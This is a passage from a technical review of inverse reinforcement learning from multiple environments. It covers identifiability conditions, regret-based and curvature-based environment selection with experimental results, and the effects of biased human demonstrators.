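The theorem limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. Even after a thousand tasks without an objection, the next task can depend on a state that hasn't mattered before, and the learner may be wrong about it. Amin and colleagues prove a partial converse. If no possible task could make the learner err again, its estimate is within ε of the true reward in every state. But a learner that doesn't choose the tasks can't ensure that it reaches that point.

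The learner has a better chance of identifying the person's preferences if it can choose the task rewards, even in an environment it can't change. Amin and colleagues let the learner set each task reward to the negative of its current estimate of the person's own rewards. If the estimate were exactly right, the task reward would cancel the person's own rewards, and the person would be indifferent between all policies. If the estimate is wrong and the policies differ enough, some policy will be noticeably worse than another, and the person's objection to it will give the learner new information.

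If every policy leads to the same state occupancy, the person has no real choice and the learner can't discover anything. More generally, the learner can't measure any combination of rewards that comes out the same under every policy. Amin and colleagues capture this with a number they call the spread. They list the occupancies of the available policies, subtract the average, and measure how much the policies vary in the direction where they vary least. (In technical terms, this is the d-th singular value of the centred matrix of occupancies.) If the spread is above zero, the learner can bring its error in every state down to

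ε √((m − 1)/2) / spread

with O(d² log(d/ε)) task rewards, where m is the number of policies compared.

Suppose an environment has a home worth 0, a restaurant and a park. The person can stay at home, spend all their time in the restaurant or spend all of it in the park. The spread is then 0.58, and the error is at most 1.7ε. If the park option instead lets them spend only a tenth of their time there and the rest at home, the spread falls to 0.07 and the limit on the error rises to 14ε. The learner can still work out what the park is worth, but the park's worth has much less effect on the value of the person's policies.

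The number of policies can be enormous, but the learner may use a small, varied selection of them. A more problematic condition is that the learner has to propose bad policies, because it learns nothing unless someone objects. Its estimate makes all the policies look equally good, and the proof assumes that it happens to propose a bad one each time.

### Learning from environments that happen to differ

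Often the learner chooses neither the environments nor the task rewards. It might have recordings of the same driver in two cities. If the driver is Boltzmann-rational with a known noise level λ, Cao and colleagues give an exact description of what one city leaves unknown. Choose any number v(s) for each state s. Then the reward

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, makes the observed policy π optimal for a person of this kind. The numbers v(s) are the values of being in each state, which stayed free in the earlier count of equations.

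A second environment helps because it changes what each action leads to. Suppose a driver at a junction turns left 70% of the time and right 30%. Turning left is then worth λ ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85λ, more than turning right. The driver may prefer the left-hand road itself, where it leads, or both. In another city, both roads lead to the same square, and the driver turns left 60% of the time. The destinations are now equal, so the left-hand road itself must be worth 0.41λ more. The other 0.44λ in the first city came from where the roads led.

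Two environments don't have to match this neatly, and they rarely do. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed their test for identifying the reward up to a constant. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed, though they differed only in the probability that a move went astray, which was 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other. The test also extends to three or more environments.

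The environments can even be the same if the people in them differ in patience. Cao and colleagues show that policies under two different discount factors may be enough, provided the people share one reward function and the learner knows each person's discount factor.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows what can happen without that knowledge. In its toy example with two observed policies, every pair of discount factors had a reward that explained both policies perfectly, but about 40% of these rewards poorly predicted behaviour in new tasks.

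Rolland and colleagues also found that the learner can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward. This is possible when watching the person there would not rule out any more rewards. In one test, a person moved through a grid while wind pushed them in random directions. Nothing they did affected the wind, so the learner could not identify the reward from any number of environments. But after four environments with different wind patterns, adding more did not rule out any more rewards. Any reward that fitted those four also gave the right policy under other wind patterns.

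Rolland and colleagues found the same in a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes for reasons beyond its control. Two environments supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward, but that was enough to predict the company's investments in a third environment with much more volatile productivity. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and investment), the two environments determined the weights exactly. The data alone couldn't have justified this assumption about what the company values.

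### When two environments are too alike

These tests assume the learner knows the person's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that when the learner has only a limited number of demonstrations, it can still reach badly wrong conclusions from a pair of environments that passes the test.

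Their example has two states, and the person prefers the second. In the first environment, the person's actions have no effect, so they choose at random. In the second, one action in the first state raises the probability of staying there by a small amount, β. Any β above zero is enough to pass the test. But if β is 0.01, the person takes that action about 49.8% of the time, and someone with exactly the opposite preference would take it about 50.2% of the time. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes around 200,000 observed choices in that state. With fewer, the learner may infer the opposite preference. In a new environment where the actions matter, it would then leave the better state whenever it could.

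Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle, θ, that measures how well two environments complement each other. Each environment leaves certain changes to the reward undetectable, and these changes form a flat space. The two spaces always share one direction, which corresponds to adding a harmless constant to the reward, so θ is the angle between them in the next closest direction. If the reward nearly explains the behaviour in both environments, the loss in any new environment is at most a fixed multiple of 1/sin²(θ/2). When θ is small, halving it makes this limit about four times as large.

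They tested this in a windy grid, with one environment where the wind blew north and another where it blew east, and varied the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. Stronger wind made the angle larger, and the learner's reward then worked better in new environments.

The limit on the loss also depends on how noisy the person's choices are. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the limit grows exponentially as the noise falls, because someone who almost never takes the worse action gives the learner very few examples of it to count.

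## How does an algorithm find the environment where its current estimate would fail most?

Amin and Singh's greedy rule picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, including ones that would never change how the learner acts. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead look for the environment where acting on the current estimate would lose the most reward, and observe the person there. They assume the person is Boltzmann-rational, and their learner sees only trajectories.

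### The cost of not knowing the reward

Suppose the learner has to act on the person's behalf in an environment with dynamics T. If the person's reward is R and the learner follows policy π, the loss is

V*(R, T) − V(R, T, π),

which is the value of the best policy for R minus the value of π. The learner doesn't know R, but it has a belief, which gives each candidate reward a probability. The Bayesian regret of π is its average loss under this belief. In each environment, some policy makes this regret as small as possible. The learner chooses the environment where even that policy has the largest regret:

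max_T min_π E_R[V*(R, T) − V(R, T, π)].

Under the maximin objective, the learner can tailor its policy to the environment, so any remaining regret comes only from not knowing the reward.

The minimisation simplifies because a policy's value is linear in the reward. A policy's average value over all the candidate rewards equals its value under the average reward, so the best policy is the optimal one for the average reward. As the first version of the paper points out, the smallest regret in an environment is the average of the best values under each candidate, minus the best value under the average reward.

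This example uses numbers from Kleine Buening and colleagues' conference slides. A person walks through a maze until they reach square A or square B, where the run ends. A is known to be worth 1. The learner's current estimate gives B a 0.7 probability of being worth 1 and a 0.3 probability of being worth nothing, so B is worth 0.7 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.531 from six steps away and 0.282 from 12. The learner can wall off B and put A six steps away, or leave both squares open, with A 12 steps away and B six steps away.

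| | B walled off | Both open |
|---|---|---|
| Best value if B is worth 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Best value if B is worth nothing | 0.531 | 0.282 |
| Average of these, weighted by the belief | 0.531 | 0.457 |
| Best value under the average reward | 0.531 (go to A) | 0.372 (go to B) |
| Regret | 0 | 0.085 |

The learner chooses the open maze. All the regret there comes from the 30% chance that B is worthless, in which case the learner would walk to B and miss a reward worth 0.282. (The slides give the product as 0.06, but 0.3 × 0.282 is 0.085.)

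Regret depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If A were seven steps away instead of 12 in the open maze, the learner would go to A and lose only 0.037 on average. An optimal person would reveal the truth about B equally well in both versions. So regret measures how much the answer matters to the learner, which isn't quite the same as how much a demonstration will reveal.

If the person is optimal and the dynamics involve no chance, an environment with regret above zero always lets the learner rule out at least one candidate, though possibly only one of thousands. Regret above zero means that no single path is best under every candidate, so whatever path the person takes must be a mistake under at least one of them.

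Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used a similar idea within a single environment. Their learner finds the state from which its current policy could plausibly lose the most, and asks the person what to do there. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the loss may come from a choice several steps later, where a question would be more useful. Watching a whole trajectory helps because the learner also sees the person's later choices.

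If the regret is zero in every available environment, then acting on the average reward is optimal in all of them, provided the learner's belief gives the true reward some probability (Lemma 4.1 of the paper). Losses are never negative, so an average of zero means that the loss is zero under every candidate reward, including the true one. The learner may still know nothing about squares that no sensible policy would visit, but Kleine Buening and colleagues regard demonstrations on those squares as wasted.

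The paper gives no bound on how many demonstrations this takes. With a Boltzmann-rational person, the regret will generally never reach exactly zero, because such a person could take any path under any reward, so no candidate's probability ever falls to zero. Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person, but their learner chooses only where the person starts. Villin and colleagues later proved one for choosing dynamics, using a different selection rule that also did better than the rule described here in their comparison.

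### Updating the belief across environments

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their Bayesian algorithm ED-BIRL (environment design for Bayesian IRL). In each round, the learner samples rewards from its current belief, treats them as equally likely, and finds the environment with the largest regret over that sample. It then watches the person act in that environment and updates its belief using all the trajectories so far.

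For the update, the learner needs to know how likely each observed action is under each candidate. ED-BIRL assumes that in state s the person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(c Q*(s, a)). Here Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally from then on, and c says how reliably the person chooses well. (Cao and colleagues' noisy person allows for their own future errors, but this one doesn't.) Once the reward is fixed, what the person does in one environment has no bearing on what they do in another, so the learner can multiply the probabilities:

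P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ ∏₍ₛ,ₐ₎ π(a | s; R, Tᵢ).

The products run over every environment Tᵢ and every state-action pair in the trajectories observed there. R is the same in every environment, but Q* depends on the dynamics, so the learner has to solve each environment again for every reward it considers. This limits ED-BIRL to small problems.

In the open maze, suppose c is 10 and the person's only real choice is which way to go at the start. They will go to A 94% of the time if B is worthless, and 8% of the time if B is worth 1. The probability that B is worthless rises from 30% to 84% after one trip to A, and to 98% after two. By then, the regret in this maze has fallen from 0.085 to 0.004, so the learner will probably move on to another one. With c = 1, the same two trips would raise the probability only to 42%.

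### Searching the set of environments

Trying every environment is often impossible. In one experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 50 states and gave the learner 15 options for the dynamics in each state, which makes about 6 × 10⁵⁸ environments. But the learner could set each state's dynamics independently, which makes a fast search possible.

The search is a variant of value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. The learner keeps one set of values for each candidate reward and another for the average reward. In each state, it picks the option with the largest gap between the average value of the best continuations under each candidate reward and the value of the best continuation under the average reward. It then updates all the values and repeats until they settle. Each sweep compares 750 options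 (50 × 15). The result approximates the maximin environment.

In all ten rounds of this experiment, ED-BIRL's estimates lost less value on average than estimates learned from a fixed environment or from randomly chosen ones. The averages cover five random problems with 500 test environments each. ED-BIRL's estimates did slightly better even in the original environment, where the fixed-environment learner had received all ten of its demonstrations.

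Without such structure, or with only simulators and no explicit description of the dynamics, the learner has to test environments one by one. For each environment, it trains one policy on its best guess of the reward and another on each candidate reward. It then adds up how much the best-guess policy loses under the candidates. With k candidates, this takes k + 1 policy optimisations per environment. The learner can save time by testing only a random subset of environments.

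### A version for larger problems

For robots and other problems with continuous states, the 2024 version of the paper adds a second algorithm, ED-AIRL. It builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the person and a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two apart. The discriminator contains the term

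g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the estimated reward. The other two terms have the same form as the undetectable change to the reward built from Φ, so they can absorb a part of the apparent reward that should not carry over to other dynamics. To combine several environments, Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same g for all of them but give each its own policy and its own h.

AIRL produces a single estimate of the reward function, not a probability distribution over reward functions. ED-AIRL therefore runs AIRL separately on the demonstrations from each environment and treats the results as equally likely candidates. It also runs AIRL on all the demonstrations together to get its main estimate. It then picks the next environment by finding where a policy trained on the main estimate performs worst according to the separate estimates.

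This ensemble is a rough substitute for a belief. An estimate from the first environment keeps its full weight even if later demonstrations contradict it. In the second round, the learner has only one candidate, which comes from the same demonstrations as the best guess. Any disagreement between the two reflects the method's instability, which Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge, more than real uncertainty about the person. Lemma 4.1 doesn't cover ED-AIRL.

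The number of candidates grows by one each round, so m rounds with n environments considered in each take on the order of nm² policy optimisations. The robot experiments below had five rounds and considered five environments in each, so choosing the environments by this procedure takes 70 policy optimisations. The continuous maze had ten rounds of ten environments, which takes 540. A single run on a robot task took between half a day and a day on one machine.

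### Finding three goals and the lava

The maze example at the start of this report comes from a test of ED-BIRL. Each goal is worth 1 and each lava square −1. The learner can add, remove or move walls but can't change the goals or the lava. It receives two trajectories in each maze, so the three rounds that revealed the goals and the lava took six. Each new maze made the person go to a goal that the learner hadn't yet identified.

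Kleine Buening and colleagues compared this with watching the person in one fixed maze and in random mazes, where each square had a 30% chance of being blocked. Neither approach revealed all three goals. Random walls often didn't change which goal was nearest, and sometimes they shut the person in. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such unsolvable mazes useless, but Villin and colleagues later found that they can be informative. If a person whose choices are noisy wanders evenly, this shows that the reachable squares are equally valuable.

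In a second layout, strips of lava made it hard to get the person to visit the right-hand side. ED-BIRL again found all three goals but was less precise about the lower part of the lava, which mattered less for performance. Random mazes still hadn't revealed every goal after eight rounds, even though this time no walls could shut the person in. The paper only shows pictures of the estimated rewards from a few runs and doesn't measure the errors.

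### Robots and altered physics

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-AIRL on a continuous maze and four simulated robots: Hopper (one leg), HalfCheetah (two legs), Swimmer (a chain of segments) and Ant (four legs). For each task, they made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the robots' bodies.

Every method received 50 trajectories. ED-AIRL spread them over five environments, or ten in the maze, always starting with the unaltered one. A second learner did the same but picked the other environments at random, and plain AIRL received all 50 from the unaltered environment. These three learners then trained new policies on their estimated rewards in each test environment. The other methods imitate behaviour without estimating a reward. Behavioural cloning and GAIL learned from the unaltered environment, and RIME,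 which is designed to cope with changes in dynamics, learned from random ones.

The table shows average scores in the test environments with their standard errors. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from chosen environments (ED-AIRL) | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 | −86 ± 5 |
| Reward from random environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 |
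| Reward from one environment (AIRL) | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 | −97 ± 5 |
| Imitation, random environments (RIME) | −52 ± 3 | 53 ± 2 | −11 ± 9 | −4 ± 1 | −45 ± 8 |
| Imitation, one environment (GAIL) | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 | 75 ± 4 |
| Imitation, one environment (cloning) | 22 ± 0 | 27 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 | 69 ± 1 |

(For cloning on Hopper, the paper's main table has −6, which looks like a copying error, so the figure here comes from its appendix.)

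Choosing environments did best in the maze, but choosing them at random scored slightly higher on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The difference between the two was less than two standard errors in all five tasks. The evidence that several environments are better than one is stronger, since ED-AIRL beat plain AIRL by more than two standard errors in the maze and on Hopper. On Swimmer, copying the expert worked far better than any learned reward, because the same movements kept working when gravity and the body changed. Copying also did much better on Ant, where AIRL was already known to fail.

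The demonstration environments for the maze also included one in which the agent couldn't move, so watching the agent revealed nothing. ED-AIRL consistently avoided this environment, whereas the random learner included it in nearly half of its runs. Some of ED-AIRL's lead in the maze may therefore come from avoiding useless environments rather than from finding especially good ones.

The maze shows why more data from one environment isn't enough. Plain AIRL improved little with extra trajectories, while ED-AIRL reached about 65% of expert performance after 25 trajectories and then levelled off. In the unaltered maze, the expert collected three targets in the order right, middle, left. Plain AIRL learned a reward for following that order, whereas ED-AIRL's reward didn't favour any order. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, plain AIRL's reward penalised the agent for collecting the other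 two.

### From simulated demonstrators to people

Every demonstrator in these experiments was a computer program that pursued a known reward, either with Boltzmann noise or after training as an expert. In the closest test with people, He and Dragan (2021, *Assisted Robust Reward Design*) asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write reward functions for a simulated self-driving car that had to change lanes. After each attempt, an algorithm proposed the traffic scene that it estimated would be most informative about the reward the expert intended, and the expert revised the function.

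The algorithm tended to find scenes in which the current reward made the car drive badly, even though it wasn't searching for failures. The final rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards developed using random or merely crowded scenes. This suggests that the most informative environment is often one where the current estimate fails. But the experts wrote rewards and watched the results instead of driving, so the study doesn't show how well the approach handles mistakes in people's own behaviour.

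ED-BIRL models human error with a single parameter, c, which the learner can estimate along with the reward. This parameter only sets how often the person errs. At every value of c, the modeled person is more likely to choose a better action than a worse one. No value describes someone who usually picks the worse restaurant because it is closer, so the learner will attribute this habit to the person's tastes and choose the next environment accordingly.

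## How does choosing the most informative dynamics improve on this?

Choosing environments by regret has no proven limit on how many demonstrations the learner needs. Villin and colleagues proved a limit for a different rule, which picks the dynamics that would add the most information about the reward beyond what the learner already has.

Their learner chooses from a fixed list of dynamics and can reuse each one any number of times. The goal is to minimize the estimate's largest loss across the list. As in Cao and colleagues' work, the person is Boltzmann-rational and allows for their own future errors, and the learner knows the noise level (an appendix allows small departures from this). The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, but this doesn't restrict the rewards in the experiments, which use a separate feature for every state and action.

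### Curvature as information

Suppose a person chooses once between home, which is worth 0, and a restaurant worth r, and the odds that they go out are e^(4r) to 1. If r is 0, they go out half the time, and increasing r by 0.1 raises this to 60%. If r is 1, they go out 98.2% of the time, and increasing r by 0.1 only raises this to 98.8%. We therefore learn the most about r from the person's choice when they are close to indifferent.

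Curvature measures this. As r increases, the value of the person's situation rises at a rate equal to p, the probability that they go out. Curvature is the second derivative of that value with respect to r, so it measures how quickly p changes with r. Here it equals 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when r is 0 and 0.07 when r is 1. The learner therefore needs about 14 times as many choices to estimate r equally well when r is 1 as when r is 0.

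With several unknown rewards, the curvature is a matrix that gives a number for each direction, or weighted combination of the rewards. If a person chooses between a restaurant and a park, their choices reveal the difference between the two rewards but not the sum, so the curvature along the sum is zero. It is also zero for the rewards of places the person can't reach and for undetectable changes of the kind built from Φ.

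The dynamics, not the reward, determine which directions have zero curvature. The learner can therefore find these directions before watching anyone, by simulating a person who acts at random. When it estimates the reward from an environment's data, it ignores any apparent evidence about that environment's zero-curvature directions, because such evidence is due to chance.

### Scoring the available dynamics

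Adding up the curvatures from every round so far gives the information the learner has accumulated. Once there is enough of it, the true reward lies, with high probability, inside an ellipsoid centred on the estimate. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the learner has a lot of information and wide where it has little. (Amin and colleagues' ellipsoid contained the true reward with certainty, because they assumed an optimal person.)

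Write C for the accumulated information and C_P for the curvature under dynamics P. The score of P is

g(P) = max_v (vᵀC_P v) / (vᵀC v),

where v runs over the directions that at least one environment on the list can reveal. The score is high if P has a lot of curvature in some direction where the learner has little information.

The loss from acting on the estimate under P is at most g(P)β², where β² sets the size of the ellipsoid and is the same for all dynamics. This works because curvature determines both how much a demonstration reveals and how much loss an error in the reward causes, since such an error only matters if it changes behaviour. So the limit on the loss is weakest for the dynamics with the highest score, which are also the dynamics where a demonstration would add the most information.

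The scores also take little computation because they reuse policies that the learner has already found while estimating the reward. For the regret rule, choosing among 100 environments in round 50 takes on the order of 5,000 extra policy optimisations.

### A warm-up and then a greedy choice

The curvature depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. It can only calculate the curvature at its current estimate, and early estimates may be poor. Villin and colleagues therefore split the procedure into two phases:

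1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through the list in turn (round-robin), whatever it has seen.
2. In the active phase, it scores every environment using its current estimate, watches the person in the one with the highest score, re-estimates the reward and repeats.

Suppose the list has ten environments. In nine of them, the person chooses between the restaurant and the park, with only the street layout changing. In the tenth, they choose between staying at home and a trip that takes in both places. The restaurant and the park are each worth 0.33, and the noise level is the same as before. In the first nine environments the person picks each option half the time, and every demonstration adds 2 units of information about the difference between the rewards. In the tenth they take the trip 93% of the time, and every demonstration adds 0.5 units about the sum. (These are curvatures along directions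 of length one.)

| Rounds completed | Information about the difference | Information about the sum | Score of each of the nine | Score of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (end of warm-up) | 18 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 11 | 18 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 18 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 18 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

After the warm-up, the learner chooses the tenth environment eight times in a row, although a demonstration in any of the others provides four times as much information in absolute terms. Over those eight rounds, the ellipse around its estimate goes from being six times as long as it is wide to only twice as long as it is wide. From then on, the learner chooses the tenth environment about half the time. If it had kept going through the list in turn, it would have needed 90 rounds to watch the person nine times in the tenth environment.

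### What the guarantee covers

Scores can't stay high over many rounds. In the example, the product of the information in the two directions is 18 × 0.5 = 9 after the warm-up and 18 × 1 = 18 one round later. It doubled because that round's score was 1. In general, a round with score g multiplies the product by at least 1 + g. But each round can add only a limited amount of information in each direction, so if the list can reveal d independent directions, the product after k rounds is at most of order k^d. The highest score therefore has to fall roughly as d log(k)/k.

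Combining this with the limit on the loss gives the paper's main result, Theorem 3.6. After N trajectories in total, the largest loss on the list is at most of order

d × d* / N,

ignoring logarithms. Here d* is d adjusted for the person's noise level and for any chance in the dynamics. The loss falls as 1/N, although errors in the estimated reward shrink only as 1/√N, because small errors change the person's policy only slightly away from the best one. Halving the error divides the loss by about four.

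The number of available dynamics affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For a learner that cycles through the list, the same analysis gives an upper limit of order d* times the number of dynamics, divided by N. In the example, active selection replaces a factor of ten with a factor of two. But these are only upper limits, and they favour active selection only if the list is longer than d. The maze experiment below has 100 mazes and as many as 244 directions to learn, so the theorem doesn't explain why active selection did better there.

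The theorem also requires a warm-up long enough for the estimate to be reliable. With trajectories of 100 steps, as in the experiments, the learner must see more than ten million trajectories to meet this condition, even if there is only one direction to learn. The experiments used 100 trajectories. Villin and colleagues call the condition conservative and treat the warm-up length as a setting to choose by hand.

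Theorem 3.7 covers environments that aren't on the list. The loss there has a second part, which doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. It comes from directions that affect behaviour in the new environment but that no environment on the list reveals. If all ten environments had offered the choice between the restaurant and the park, the learner would have needed a different list to predict reliably whether the person would take the trip. This part of the loss is zero if behaviour in the new environment depends only on directions that the list reveals. Rolland and colleagues had already found that a learner can predict behaviour in such an environment without knowing the whole reward, and the theorem extends this to cases where the condition is only partly met.

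### Ten environments with different degrees of diversity

The first experiment used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Villin and colleagues built four kinds of list from these environments, using the angles that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour introduced to measure how well two environments complement each other. Each list had ten environments, and the learner saw one trajectory per round for 100 rounds.

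On lists of equivalent environments, every method did about equally well, since all ten environments reveal the same thing. On more diverse lists, learners that watched only one environment stopped improving. On "uniformly diverse" lists, active selection visited the environments about equally often, much as round-robin does. Active selection helped most on "arbitrarily diverse" lists, where environments differ widely in how much they have in common with the rest. There the learner concentrated on the five environments that had most in common with the others and on the most isolated one, which resembles the tenth environment in the example.

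The names of the last two kinds are a little misleading. The uniformly diverse lists were meant to have an angle of 45° between every pair of environments, but the appendix reports an average of only 0.03 radians, or about 2°. The average for the arbitrarily diverse lists is about 33°. So the two kinds differ in how much diversity they have as well as in how evenly it is spread, and the experiment can't show which difference made active selection more useful.

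Villin and colleagues then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 environments that weren't on the lists. The table shows the largest loss in any of them, multiplied by 100, with standard errors over 20 runs.

| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the first round | 2.86 ± 0.02 | 12.63 ± 0.14 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 ± 0.02 | 13.63 ± 0.15 |
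| Regret rule | 3.32 ± 0.02 | 16.52 ± 0.22 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 ± 0.02 | 19.59 ± 0.19 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 ± 0.16 | 24.36 ± 0.09 |
| Imitation, random environments (RIME) | 4.91 ± 0.03 | 24.47 ± 0.34 |
| Imitation, one environment (cloning) | 15.05 ± 0.18 | 20.01 ± 0.10 |
| Imitation, one environment (GAIL) | 26.62 ± 0.37 | 96.06 ± 0.42 |

Active selection beat the regret rule on both kinds of list, and on the uniformly diverse lists even round-robin did slightly better than the regret rule. But the choice of list mattered much more than the choice of rule. Every method that estimated a reward from several environments lost about four to six times as much after learning from the arbitrarily diverse lists as from the uniformly diverse ones. A possible explanation, based on Theorem 3.7, is that the arbitrarily diverse lists left more of the relevant directions uncovered.

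The experiments used a variant of the score that combines the gains in all directions instead of taking only the largest. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, the original score gave a loss of 15.23, only a little better than the regret rule's. Much of the advantage in the table comes from the choice of variant.

### A hundred mazes

The second experiment used seven-by-seven mazes like those of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Three squares were goals, each with a random reward that the simulated person collected by waiting there. The learner could choose from 100 mazes that ranged from almost empty to so full of walls that the person couldn't reach any goal.

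Active selection from the first round needed 20 trajectories to reduce the largest loss to the level round-robin reached after 100. By then, round-robin had visited every maze exactly once. Active selection also did better than round-robin and the regret rule when the list had only five or 20 mazes.

The warm-up was a disadvantage. Villin and colleagues gave it a third of the rounds, too few to visit every maze once, and the two-phase learner took about 60 trajectories to catch up with the learner that skipped the warm-up. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, the loss rose steadily with the length of the warm-up. A warm-up of one third raised the loss by about 15%, and using round-robin throughout roughly tripled it.

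Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may cover the neglected directions first even without a warm-up. It does in the example with ten environments. A learner that skips the warm-up would alternate between the two kinds of choice from the start, so after ten rounds it would have watched the trip five times instead of once. After 18 rounds, both learners would have watched it equally often. The warm-up is still a safeguard if poor early estimates make the wrong environments look informative, but this caused little trouble in the experiments.

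Updating the estimate between rounds matters more. In one variant, the learner chose every environment in advance, calculating the curvatures as if the reward were zero everywhere. This variant worked almost as well as the full method on the random environments, but it did worse than round-robin in the mazes.

### Is an unsolvable maze informative?

In about a third of the 100 mazes, walls cut the person off from every goal. The active rule often chose these mazes, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that such mazes "yield no information at all".

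In Villin and colleagues' model, a person with nothing to gain chooses every action equally often. This behaviour is informative because even a small difference in value would visibly change it. At the noise level in the experiments, the person would choose an action 7.4 times as often as one worth 0.1 less. So if the person wanders around a large open area, the learner can infer that the goals must be elsewhere.

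An optimal person with nothing to gain may do anything, including stay where they are. If they stay, the learner can't tell whether they like that square or see no reason to leave it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulated person also chose evenly among equally good actions, so their statement is too strong even on their own assumptions. It does hold for a person who can't move, because the rewards depend only on where the person is, so every possible reward predicts the same behaviour.

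A learner that doesn't know where the goals are can't tell in advance which mazes are unsolvable. The regret rule will itself choose an unsolvable maze if enough of the candidate rewards place a goal within reach. But the inference from wandering is reliable only if people do wander when every goal is blocked. A real person might sit down instead, and a learner that expects them to wander would conclude that they value the square where they sat.

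### Entropy and comparisons

In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) generate environments that maximise the entropy of the person's behaviour, making it as hard to predict as possible. They report that this finds informative environments efficiently and improves the learned reward.

If the person is optimal and never has to break a tie, the learner is uncertain about their behaviour only because it doesn't know the reward. The entropy of the predicted behaviour is exactly the information the learner can expect to gain about the reward. In the earlier example with 12 equally likely rewards, this entropy is 1.58 bits for a maze that splits the rewards into three groups of four, 1 bit for an even split into two groups, and 0.65 bits for a split into ten and two. Amin and Singh's greedy rule ranks the mazes in the same order. If the person is noisy, part of the entropy comes from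 the noise. The behaviour of someone who chooses at random whatever the reward is has the highest possible entropy but reveals nothing about the reward, so the learner has to subtract the entropy that would remain if it knew the reward.

A learner can also use information gain to choose environments for its questions. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show people two routes a robot could take and ask which they prefer. The person doesn't have to demonstrate anything, and the environment can be imaginary. The learner assumes that people's choices are Boltzmann-rational.

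To construct a question, the algorithm draws several very different candidate rewards from its current belief and works out the best route under each. It then picks the pair of routes that should give the most informative answer. An outer search repeats this in different environments, for example with other objects on a table or other surfaces on the roads. It uses the results so far to decide which environment to try next.

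With simulated users, the final estimates had correlations with the true rewards of 0.998 in a landing game, 0.979 in a tabletop task and 0.906 in a delivery task. Choosing environments this way generally beat choosing them at random, except in the delivery task, where random routes in random environments also did well.

Tung and colleagues also tested the method with 25 people, who answered six questions per task for each method. The table gives the median correlation between the estimated and the intended reward.

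| Method | Tabletop | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Routes based on the average estimate, in one environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between the first two methods on the tabletop task wasn't statistically significant. Participants found CRED's questions easier to answer and less mentally demanding. But the researchers had told them what to prefer, such as keeping the robot's cup of coffee away from electronics, to have a correct reward for comparison. The study therefore shows that people can convey an assigned preference in six answers, which may be easier than judging what they themselves want.

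## What goes wrong when the person is biased and the algorithm does not know it?

A systematic bias pushes every observation in the same direction, unlike random error, so an algorithm that doesn't account for the bias becomes more confident in a wrong answer as it gets more observations. The damage depends on the environment as well as the bias. Amin and Singh's search with gambles fails when people misjudge probabilities, but the later search with bonuses works even for short-sighted people.

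### A precise estimate of the wrong value

In the gamble search, the person can stay in a state for good or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. Amin and Singh assume an optimal person, who weighs the probabilities correctly. Many people don't. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted a curve to people's choices between gambles, in which a probability p affects the choice as if it were

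w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

with c at about 0.61 for gains. Someone with this curve treats a 1% chance as 5.5%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 99% chance as 91%.

Suppose a state is worth 0.5 to this person, on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best). A gamble with probability p of the best state is worth w(p) to them, but the learner treats it as worth p.

| Gamble | Chance of the best state | What the chance counts as | Choice | Learner's range for the state |
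|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.421 | stays | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.568 | gambles | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.488 | stays | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.526 | gambles | 0.625 to 0.688 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.506 | gambles | 0.625 to 0.656 |
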